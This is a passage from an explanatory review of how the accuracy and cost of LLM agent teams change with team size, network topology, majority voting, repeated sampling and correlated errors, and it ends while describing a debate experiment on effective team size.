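# How the performance of language-model agent teams changes with agent count and communication topology

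## Agent count, network shape and message rounds: what is varied and what is measured

A large language model is a neural network, trained on text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Since about 2023, developers have built systems in which several copies of such a model, called agents, work together on one task. Each agent has its own instructions, and the agents read one another's messages. They may debate a maths problem, take turns working on a piece of software in specialist roles, or split a research question between them. Most groups are small, but one network reportedly had over a thousand agents.

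Whether a larger team performs better has to be tested by experiment, which takes a lot of computation because each added agent uses more. For single models, prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as model size, data and computing power grow, so developers can use small training runs to forecast large ones. Researchers have looked for a similar curve for agent teams, to learn whether results from small teams can predict the performance of large ones, or whether performance levels off or declines at sizes that those results don't predict.

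### Agents, teams and rounds

An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own prompt and context (the text the model takes as input). It can produce messages, answers or tool calls (requests to run a search or execute code, for example). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 260 configurations, describes an agent as a loop. At each step, the model takes the agent's history as input and picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history. By this definition, a model that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still one agent, because a single loop makes all the decisions.

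The agents in a team can all run on the same model, as they do in many experiments. They then differ only in their role instructions, the messages they have received, and the randomness in how each word is selected.

Team size, N, is the number of agents that work on one task. It can differ from the number of nodes in the network. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) introduces MacNet, a system that places one agent on every node and another on every link between nodes. Team size in MacNet is therefore the number of nodes plus the number of links, so 15 nodes in a line have 29 agents, while 15 nodes that all connect to each other have 120.

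A round is one step in which agents read the messages they can see and revise their answers. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination puzzles, uses a strict version from the theory of distributed computing. In each synchronous round, every agent reads what its direct neighbours sent and writes a new message to each of them. A round in MacNet is a much smaller unit, an exchange between two adjacent agents, so the two papers' round counts can't be meaningfully compared.

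The experiments usually measure the share of tasks the team gets right. The better ones also record the resources it used.

### Four quantities behind the phrase "more agents"

When a study reports a gain from "more agents", the phrase may mean more samples, nodes, model calls or tokens, which grow at quite different rates.

Increasing the number of samples means making more independent attempts at the same task and combining them with a fixed rule, such as a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes sampling from communication using threads. A thread is a series of model calls whose only inputs are the task and that thread's own earlier output. Whatever its designers call it, a system is a set of samples until a call has another thread's output as input, at which point the system communicates.

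Nodes are the points in a network through which messages pass. Calls are separate runs of the model. N agents over T rounds make about N × T calls, multiplied by the number of steps per round if each agent takes several steps with tools. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Token counts grow fastest because agents have to read each other's messages.

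Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out by how much. Let one ordinary attempt cost c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer, and suppose that from the second round on every agent reads the prompt plus the previous answers of all N − 1 peers. The whole discussion then uses as many tokens as

N·T + (T − 1)·N·(N − 1)·r

independent attempts, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of one attempt. Take prompts and answers of equal length, so that r is one half. Five agents over three rounds supply five independent first answers, occupy five nodes, make 15 calls, and spend the tokens of 35 separate attempts. Ten agents over three rounds make 30 calls and spend the tokens of 120 attempts. So the team has doubled and its bill has more than tripled. Where agents reread the entire transcript in every round, even the five-agent discussion costs 52.5 attempts.

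Comparing this team of five with one agent that answers once therefore changes four things, so readers can't tell from the scores which of them mattered.

### Chains, stars, trees, meshes and random graphs

A team's topology is the graph of which agents can send messages to which, with agents as nodes and channels as edges. It matters only if agents cannot exchange information outside those channels. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) let agents communicate only with direct neighbours, because a notice board that every agent could read would make all topologies equally dense.

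In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. *Cut the Crap* (2024) gives the example of MetaGPT, a software-writing system in which a "product manager" agent takes the user's request and passes it on to an architect, an engineer and a tester. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't communicate with each other. If the central agent also divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, it is called an orchestrator. In a binary tree, one root agent has two children, each of which has two children of its own, and so on. In a mesh, or complete graph, every agent has a channel to every other.

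A random graph lies between the sparse shapes and the mesh. It keeps a random selection of a mesh's edges, and MacNet ensures that the network stays connected. With 15 nodes, such a graph can have from 14 to 105 edges, so the label "random" alone doesn't determine how much communication the graph requires or how far apart its agents are. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) explains that a few random shortcuts can bring distant agents close together without the communication load of a full mesh.

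Labels are an unreliable guide to how a team communicates, because papers can label the same method differently. In debate, a popular method, all agents answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise. *G-Designer* (2024) lists debate among the non-interactive designs, whereas *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* treats it as a fully connected graph. Presumably the first label describes a single round, during which agents exchange no messages, and the second describes what they exchange between rounds. A description of a team therefore needs both edges and rounds, since either alone can mislead.

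A graph's diameter, D, is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another by the shortest route. Here are four shapes with 15 nodes and two-way channels.

| Shape | Edges | Diameter | Most neighbours of any agent | Rounds at 2D + 1 | Token cost of those rounds, in single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 14 | 14 | 2 | 29 | 827 |
| Star | 14 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 131 |
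| Binary tree | 14 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 363 |
| Mesh | 105 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 255 |

The fifth column uses a rule from Grötschla and colleagues, who allow 2D + 1 rounds for problems on which the whole network must agree, enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. The last column extends the token formula above from the mesh to any graph by counting one message in each direction along every edge, again with r at one half.

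The number of edges determines how many messages are sent in a round. Agents can work in parallel within a round, but a message needs at least as many rounds as the diameter to cross the network. A network with fewer edges therefore needs fewer attempts per round but can need more in total if its diameter is larger. With 15 agents, a mesh has 7.5 times as many edges as a chain, and three rounds take 255 attempts on the mesh and 73 on the chain. But the first round only produces opening answers, so in three rounds a message on the chain covers only two of its 14 steps. If each network runs until every agent has heard from every other, the chain takes more than three times as many attempts as the mesh.

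The star seems to do well on both measures, but it depends heavily on its hub. The hub must read 14 messages in every round and pass on everything the other agents send each other, so one misreading there can reach the whole team. The chain has a similar problem that develops more slowly, because 13 agents restate a message before it gets from one end to the other.

The differences become extreme as the network grows. At 1,023 nodes, a chain has a diameter of 1,022 and a binary tree has a diameter of 18, while a mesh has N(N − 1)/2 = 522,753 edges.

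### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose one agent, answering once, gets 60% of a set of questions right, and a team of five that talks for three rounds gets 70%. (The figures are invented.) The ten points look like the value of teamwork. But the team spent the tokens of 35 attempts, and perhaps a vote over 35 independent attempts by the same model would have got 71%. In that case extra computation contributed 11 points and the conversation took one away. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the general case as an identity:

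team − single pass = (team − best without communication at the team's budget) + (best without communication at that budget − single pass)

Only the first bracket concerns coordination. An experiment that reports the left-hand side alone leaves the split open.

The remedy is to give one agent and a team the same total budget, but experimenters must choose whether to match tokens, calls or turns. Kim and colleagues match the maximum number of iterations, so each member of a team gets fewer steps than the lone agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, match thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. In their sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, and the workers on those steps share the token budget equally. This is a clean way to hold the amount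 of reasoning constant, but it doesn't count the text that agents read from each other, which accounts for a large part of total token use in a dense network.

No experiment can equalise every resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six (thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, number of independent samples, and use of outside tools) and proposes a rule that doesn't require exact equality. A gain can be credited to communication only if the team beats a non-communicating baseline that used at least as many resources. A gain can be ruled out if such a baseline did at least as well with no more resources. The comparison shows little about teamwork if the team beats a baseline that used less or loses to one that used more.

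Tran and Kiela use a theorem from information theory to argue what to expect when a single agent and a team have equal budgets. If agents compute their messages M from a full context C, the messages can't carry more information about the answer Y than the context does: I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C). An ideal reader of the whole context should therefore do at least as well as a reader of the messages. But real models lose track of facts in long inputs, and Tran and Kiela allow that a team that filters and divides the material might recover what a single pass misses. The argument also assumes that one agent has all the evidence, while some tasks scatter it over several agents from the start. The inequality is a good reason to distrust easy claims that teams do better, but it doesn't determine which will do better in a particular comparison.

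### Candidate curves

Write P(N) for the share of tasks that a team of N solves. Four shapes compete to describe it.

A power law has the form P(N) = C − A·N^(−α), where C is the level that performance approaches as the team grows. Each doubling of the team shrinks the remaining distance to C by a constant factor. With α at one half, each doubling removes about 29% of that distance. Performance keeps rising as agents are added, but each new agent adds less than the one before.

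A logistic curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and flattens out. *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes one in the logarithm of the number of nodes:

P(N) = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log N − α)))

Here δ is the floor, γ is the total rise, α is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, and β controls the steepness. With a natural logarithm, e^(−β log N) equals N^(−β), so the curve approaches its ceiling as a power law does. Data from large teams alone could hardly distinguish this curve from a power law. Telling them apart requires measurements at one, two and four nodes, where this curve's slow start would show.

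Under saturation, P(N) = C − B·e^(−N/τ). Each added agent, rather than each doubling, removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance to C, so after a few multiples of τ further agents add almost nothing. One would expect a similar curve when the agents in a team keep making the same mistakes.

The last candidate rises and then falls. A simple version is P(N) = a + b·log N − c·N, in which each additional agent brings less benefit than the one before but the same coordination overhead. Performance peaks at N = b/c, and every agent added beyond that lowers it. A large enough team does worse than one agent alone.

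### Why a good fit proves little

In another made-up example, one agent scores 50.0% on a test, two score 54.5% and four score 58.1%. Two curves pass through all three points: a power law, P(N) = 0.707 − 0.207·N^(−0.358), and a rise-and-fall curve, P(N) = 0.51 + 0.08·log N − 0.01·N, where log is the natural logarithm. At eight agents the power law gives 60.9% and the rise-and-fall curve 59.6%, a gap far too small to detect with a test of 100 questions, which has a standard error of about five points. At 32 agents the power law gives 64.7% and the rise-and-fall curve 46.7%, which is worse than a single agent.

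Both fits match the data used to produce them perfectly, so the forecast here depends on the choice of formula. Three of the four formulas above can't turn downward, whatever results the small teams produce. The same problem exists in model training. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its own formula against five established ones, and only one of those five, a power law with movable breaks, can follow a curve that changes direction.

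Held-out extrapolation is the stronger test. The experimenter fits a curve to results from small teams, records its predictions for larger teams left out of the fit, and then checks them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) ranks formulas for training curves this way, by their error on points not used in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) describes the practical version as predicting the runs that use the most compute from those that use little.

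The choice of held-out points affects how hard a fitted curve is to test. Nearly any smooth curve fitted to results at 2, 4, 16 and 32 agents will pass a check at 8, because the check only requires interpolation between known values. Common forms of cross-validation, which hold out a random portion of the data, also mostly test interpolation. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) distinguishes this from extrapolation by separately examining the cases where the smallest or largest level was left out of the fit.

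*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a fitted power law summarises a regime without identifying the mechanism behind it, and recommends checking the errors that remain after the fit. If those errors are mostly positive or mostly negative at the largest sizes, the curve may already be missing a bend. For agent teams, a forecast also covers only one way of adding agents. A curve fitted to teams that vote may not hold for the same number of agents in a chain, and one fitted at three message rounds may not hold at thirty.

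## Adding independent samples and taking a vote

A team of agents can outperform one agent without communicating if its agents answer separately and then vote. They usually use a plurality vote, which selects the most common answer. When one model supplies all the answers, researchers call the method self-consistency.

Because the agents can't influence each other, we can work out the effect of adding more of them with elementary probability. Voting is therefore the easiest case for testing whether we can predict the performance of large teams from that of small ones.

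### Up to 40 votes with the models of 2023

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive study of how this method scales. They sent the same question to a model N times, scored each answer by its total similarity to the others, and returned the answer with the highest score. For multiple-choice questions, two answers counted as similar only if they were the same, so the procedure amounted to a plurality vote. Two programs rarely match exactly, so for code they used BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share.

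They tested two sizes of Llama 2 (an open model from Meta, with 13 or 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used up to 40 agents and ran each experiment ten times. GPT-4 answered each question once for comparison. The tasks were solving school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH), tracking the state of a chess game, answering exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). The table gives the percentage correct with one agent and with 40.

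| Test | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35 → 59 | 54 → 74 | 73 → 85 | 88 |
| MATH | 3 → 9 | 5 → 11 | 29 → 39 | 40 |
| Chess | 14 → 18 | 12 → 13 | 51 → 55 | 65 |
| MMLU | 42 → 51 | 55 → 60 | 59 → 70 | 77 |
| HumanEval | 14 → 18 | 24 → 33 | 67 → 73 | 88 |

Voting raised all fifteen scores, though the 70B model's one-point gain on chess is within the margin of error. On GSM8K, the 13B model needed a vote among about 15 answers to match a single answer from the 70B model. No team of 40 scored as high as a single GPT-4 model.

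Li and colleagues concluded that voting helps more on harder tasks, but this depends on whether gains are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. The 13B model's accuracy rose by 200% on MATH, the harder benchmark, and by 69% on GSM8K, but these gains were 6 and 24 percentage points. They also built an artificial task that isolates difficulty better. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to add up several products of random whole numbers and say which of a few equally likely intervals contained the total. The gain from voting grew with the number of products. It also grew with the size of the numbers until they ranged up to 100 or 200, but was smaller at 400. Voting on each intermediate step, rather than only on the final answer, raised accuracy further because an early mistake was then less likely to spoil later steps.

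The experiments in *More Agents Is All You Need* stop at 40 agents and use models that are now old. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) later tested the same method on mathematics with up to 25 agents and again found an improvement. It drew 25 answers per question and divided them into separate groups. This gives five teams of five but only one team of 15, 20 or 25, so the figures for large teams are the noisiest.

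### The majority-vote formula

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the probability that one agent gets it right. If N is odd there are no ties, and the vote is right whenever more than half of the agents are:

P(vote correct) = Σ (N choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = (N + 1)/2 to N

Each term is the probability that exactly j agents are right. The probability that a particular set of j agents is right and the rest are wrong is p^j · (1 − p)^(N − j), and there are (N choose j) such sets. With three agents, the sum simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. A vote of three is therefore right 93.9% of the time if each agent is right 85% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

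The effect of a larger team is easier to see one step at a time. Suppose 2m − 1 agents have voted and two more join. The newcomers can change the result only if a single vote decided it. If m − 1 agents were right and both newcomers are right, a wrong result becomes a right one. If m agents were right and both newcomers are wrong, the reverse happens. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

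change = (2m − 1 choose m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1)

Unless p is exactly 0 or 1, the first two factors are positive, so the change has the same sign as the last factor. Each additional pair of agents therefore helps when p is above one half and hurts when it is below.

In a large team, each added pair changes accuracy by roughly 4p(1 − p) times as much as the pair before it. At p = 0.85 this ratio is 0.51, so the gains about halve with each pair and soon become negligible. At p = 0.40 it is 0.96, so each loss is only about 4% smaller than the last, and accuracy keeps falling over many more pairs.

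With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even with less than half the votes. With enough agents, a right answer that 34% of them give will win if the other 66% split evenly over three wrong answers, but lose if 56% agree on one wrong answer.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A test usually contains questions of both kinds. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that this mixture can make the overall score rise and then fall as samples are added. In an invented test with two possible answers to each question, agents have a success rate of 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.40 on the other half.

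| Agents | Accuracy on questions at 0.85 | Accuracy on questions at 0.40 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 21.3% | 60.6% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |

As N grows, the score approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the right answer is also the most common one. A large enough team therefore does worse than one agent. The agents don't coordinate, so poor coordination can't be the cause. The score falls because adding agents eventually stops improving accuracy on the easier questions while still reducing it on the harder ones.

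The opposite shape is possible as well. If agents have a success rate of 0.85 on 40% of the questions and 0.10 on the rest, the score dips from 40% with one agent to just over 39% with three, and then climbs back towards 40%. In this case the hard questions have little left to lose, so their losses run out first. (The theorem in which Chen and colleagues list the possible shapes has its conditions the wrong way round, and would predict a steady rise for the test in the table. Their own simulations with success rates of 0.85 and 0.40 show the rise and fall.)

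Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts. As the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. It rose steadily on claims for which the model's most common verdict was right and fell steadily on the rest. With a variant in which the model discards answers it judges wrong before the vote, accuracy also rose and then fell on this dataset, but on high-school physics questions it fell and then rose.

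### Predicting the best number of votes

One agent's overall score is almost no help in predicting the effect of voting. If agents had a success rate of 0.625 on every question, instead of 0.85 on half and 0.40 on the other half, one agent would still score 62.5%. But a vote of 25 agents would score 90% rather than 57.7%, and the scores of larger teams would approach 100% rather than 50%.

The missing information is in the success rates for individual questions. To get these rates, one asks each question several times and compares the answers with the answer key. The rates then go into the formula for the change. In the invented test, the best team has three agents. Going from one agent to three raises the score by 8.9 points on the easier half and lowers it by 4.8 on the harder half, so the whole test gains 2.1. Going from three to five adds 3.41 points on the easier half and loses 3.46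 on the harder half, a tiny net loss. Going from five to seven lowers the score on the whole test by 0.7 points.

For a test with just two levels of difficulty, Chen and colleagues give the answer directly. If a share α of the questions has success rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have p₂, below it, then the score peaks near

N* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

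This comes to 3.96 for the invented test, and the nearest odd number is 3. In their simulations, the formula gave the best number of votes every time. That result mainly confirms the algebra, because the simulated questions satisfied the formula's assumptions exactly.

On AVeriTeC, a harder test, they described each question by a curve that approaches 100% or 0%. The distance from that limit after N votes is e^(−c₁N − c₂√N + c₃), and they estimated the three constants from results at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 votes. The average of these curves correlated closely with measured accuracy at 100 randomly chosen numbers of votes. This is encouraging, but any of those numbers below 100 test only interpolation, and predictions can correlate closely with measured accuracy and still be too high or too low.

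A reversal can therefore be predicted, at least for this kind of team, but only with enough samples per question. With five answers per question, a question with a success rate of 0.40 will show a majority of right answers 32% of the time. Taking the observed rates at face value would give a predicted score of 64.5% for very large teams, when the true figure is 50%. Reducing that 32% to 5% takes about 65 answers per question. Questions near the dividing line need the most samples, and their losses also continue longest as teams grow.

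### Coverage cannot fall

Voting discards a correct answer when too few agents give it. Coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one of N attempts is correct, is not affected by this. For a single task with success rate p, expected coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which never falls as N grows, because more attempts can't remove a correct one.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of maths and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per task. To estimate coverage for a smaller number of attempts, they calculated the share of all possible selections of that size that would contain at least one correct attempt. This uses more of the data than drawing a few selections at random.

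Some of the increases were large. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems (CodeContests) with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix issues in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a single attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But no model in the Pythia family solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

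They fitted the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a · N^b)

in which a and b are both negative when coverage is rising towards 100%. For any one task, the chance of still having no correct attempt shrinks exponentially. A whole test improves much more slowly because success rates differ so widely between its tasks. A task that an agent solves one time in ten is almost certain to fall within 50 attempts, whereas one that it solves one time in 10,000 still has only a 63% chance after 10,000. This is why coverage can keep rising over four orders of magnitude.

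The curve describes most of the results well, but Brown and colleagues say that it is less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it fits a set of formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH) poorly. Their published figures allow a rough held-out test. A curve through the SWE-bench results for one and five attempts correctly predicts a higher score at 250 attempts but overestimates it, at 64% instead of the measured 56%. That curve has two parameters and was fitted to only two points, so a fit to the results for all team sizes up to, say, 20 might predict better.

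### A checker turns coverage into accuracy

High coverage is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt is correct. In the invented test, seven agents reach 98.6% coverage, slightly less than the 99.2% that seven coin tosses per question would give. The agents' vote scores 63.9%.

For some tasks, a program can identify the correct attempts. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a set of tests can check code. When the checker is reliable, the team submits an attempt that passes, and its accuracy equals its coverage. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy fell far below coverage without a checker. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by plurality vote, by the scores of a reward model (a second model that rates answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. The largest improvement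 in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, and all three methods had levelled off by about 100 attempts. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but will not win a vote.

The tests that come with programming tasks are less reliable than proof checkers. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same code. In CodeContests, the tests rejected supposedly correct reference solutions for 35 of 122 problems.

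A checker does more damage by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones, because wrong rejections mostly waste attempts. In another hypothetical case, an agent solves a problem one time in 100, and a checker passes every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct and 495 wrong ones pass, so the first one that passes is correct only about 17% of the time. After 500 attempts, coverage of this problem exceeds 99%, but the chance of submitting a correct answer is still about 17%, and more attempts won't raise it.

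### Newer models leave fewer errors to correct

Voting improves scores on the old tests less than it used to. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models up to 20 attempts per question and had another model pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used about 20 times as many tokens and gained 0.4 percentage points, or one of the 250 questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 attempts. Flash-Lite peaked at around ten attempts and dropped slightly after 15, but a drop that small on so few questions may be noise.

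Voting can still correct errors in strong models, even when it adds few points to their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only two points left to gain, and it gained 1.6. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) systematically accounts for how much room each group of models has to improve. Althoubi collected eight answers per question from eight configurations of open models, and ran two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 both with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first. On MATH-500, eight votes added 1.1 points for the reasoning configurations, which had made fewer errors to begin with, and 3.5 for the others. Voting removed a quarter of the errors in both groups.

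Switching reasoning on in the same Qwen3 model made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. This makes voting worse, because errors concentrated on one answer can outnumber a modest share of right answers that would have beaten scattered errors. But reasoning also helped voting by cutting the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%.

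Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Hard questions and questions without a checker

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, because a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points while none lost more than 47. Bahuguna had fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and confirmed them on 151 questions not used to form them. Both models are weak, and Llama-3-8B was barely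 better than guessing among four options, so the proportions will differ for stronger models.

If someone with the answer key chose the best number of votes for each question, Qwen2.5-7B would reach 48.6%. Bahuguna estimates that 10 to 12 of the 14 extra points are real and the rest comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. He also tried choosing without the key, stopping early when the first eight answers mostly agreed and taking all 64 otherwise. This was no more accurate than taking 64 votes every time. Even on the questions where the answers agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

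Larger models can have the same problem. Althoubi cites a result from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions on which its answers showed more than 80% agreement. The figure is somewhat uncertain because the students who ran the model didn't record which version they used.

These results limit how Chen and colleagues' forecasts can be used. Success rates on a sample of questions with known answers can predict the best N for a whole test of the same kind, but not whether more samples will help or hurt on a particular new question.

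In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no automatic checker. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. All the questions had two possible answers, so the formula above applies directly. On the factual questions in BoolQ, majority voting changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points, depending on the model. On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the change was between −3.1 and +1.6 points. On questions about events after the models' training, accuracy with voting stayed at chance level. Each set had 100 questions or fewer, so most of these changes are well within the margin of error. Pooling all 125 votes from the five models and weighting them by confidence or by predicted popularity produced no consistent gain either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues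 explain that the models make the same mistakes, so their votes are far from independent evidence.

A fourth set, of commonsense questions called Com2Sense, produced the most dramatic figures, but they deserve little weight. For three of the four models tested on it, accuracy fell by more than 23 points under voting, in one case from 65.0% to 41.2%. That drop is possible only if agents were right about 40% of the time on the questions the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often come out differently if the sampling is repeated. Yet changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. The accuracy figures with and without voting may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

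Voting can improve accuracy in mathematics without a verifier. Li and colleagues used none on GSM8K, and voting raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also claim that voting succeeds in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers, which overstates the verifier's role. A vote succeeds when the right answer is the most common one, and a verifier matters when it isn't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had models answer each problem 200 times. The most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of MATH problems, depending on the model, and on 3.9% to 75.8% of problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. More votes from the same model can do little to reduce these shares.

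Other recent work tries to use further model calls as a partial checker. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), different models assess 12 candidate answers from one strong model, and the method selects the answer with the most support across models. This beat a plain vote among the 12 on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a system that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the branches there. It improved on a majority vote by up to 5 points. Any such method can also overturn a correct vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore separately counts the wrong answers corrected and the right answers lost, for three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. When the models could check answers by writing and running programs, different rules for overruling the vote gave similar gains in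 accuracy but lost different numbers of right answers.

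## How many of thirty debating agents contribute something new

A team's effective size is the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as its N correlated ones. It measures how much the team loses to the shared mistakes that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues described. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured effective size for teams of up to 30 agents and fitted one law to the results. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 rope-pulling data showed that output per person falls as a group grows.

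The researchers conclude that thirty debating agents often contribute little more than one, and that teams of five or fewer are enough to predict this. Both conclusions depend heavily on what counts as new information.

### Effective team size

Let an agent score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let every agent be right with probability p. One score then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the covariances between pairs raise the variance of the average to

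p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

Setting this equal to p(1 − p)/N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent agents, gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of agents falls from N when their correlation ρ is 0 to one when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation reduces it substantially. At ρ = 0.1, thirty agents are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 10.

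The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for clusters of similar respondents. It applies to an average, whereas teams usually vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula gives a true ratio of variances only if all the agents' errors have the same variance, a condition that a team of different models may not meet.

### Three regimes

The correlation may change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that it follows a power law, ρ = c·N^(−β), so that

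N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here c sets how much the agents overlap, and β how quickly the overlap fades in larger teams. For large N the denominator is roughly 1 + c·N^(1 − β), which leaves three cases:

- If β = 0, the correlation stays at c and the denominator grows in proportion to N. Effective team size approaches 1/c and stops there. This is the hard ceiling.
- If β lies between 0 and 1, the denominator grows more slowly than N, and effective team size grows roughly as N^β/c. This is sublinear growth.
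- If β is 1 or more, the denominator stays bounded and effective team size grows in proportion to N.

Two of the fits illustrate the first two cases. With c = 0.57 and β = 0, thirty agents are equivalent to 30/17.5, or about 1.7, independent agents, and three hundred would be equivalent to 1.75. With c = 0.33 and β = 0.27, the correlation falls to 0.13 at thirty agents, which makes the team equivalent to about 6.2 independent agents. Three hundred would be equivalent to 13.5 if the law still held at that size.

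They also offer a reason to expect a ceiling. Suppose each round of messages removes a fixed fraction α of the disagreement that remains. After τ rounds the correlation is 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^τ, where ρ₀ is the correlation before anyone communicates. If neither ρ₀ nor α depends on team size, the final correlation doesn't either, so β = 0. (A fuller version of this model predicts that the number of peers and the number of rounds matter only through their product.)

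### Debate and two controls

The main experiments used the small model Qwen2.5-7B in teams of 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30 agents. The teams answered 724 difficult four-option questions from MMLU (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic word problems with numeric answers (GSM-Hard), and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Every agent answered alone in the first round and then revised its answer twice.

The conditions differed in what agents read before revising their answers. In debate, each agent saw all its teammates' previous answers, with short explanations. In self-correction, the agent's own previous output filled the space reserved for teammates. In the third condition, that space held irrelevant answers that agents had given to other questions. The instructions were otherwise the same, so the two controls separate the benefit of a second attempt from the benefit of reading peers' answers.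 The first-round answers alone served as a fourth condition, equivalent to plain voting.

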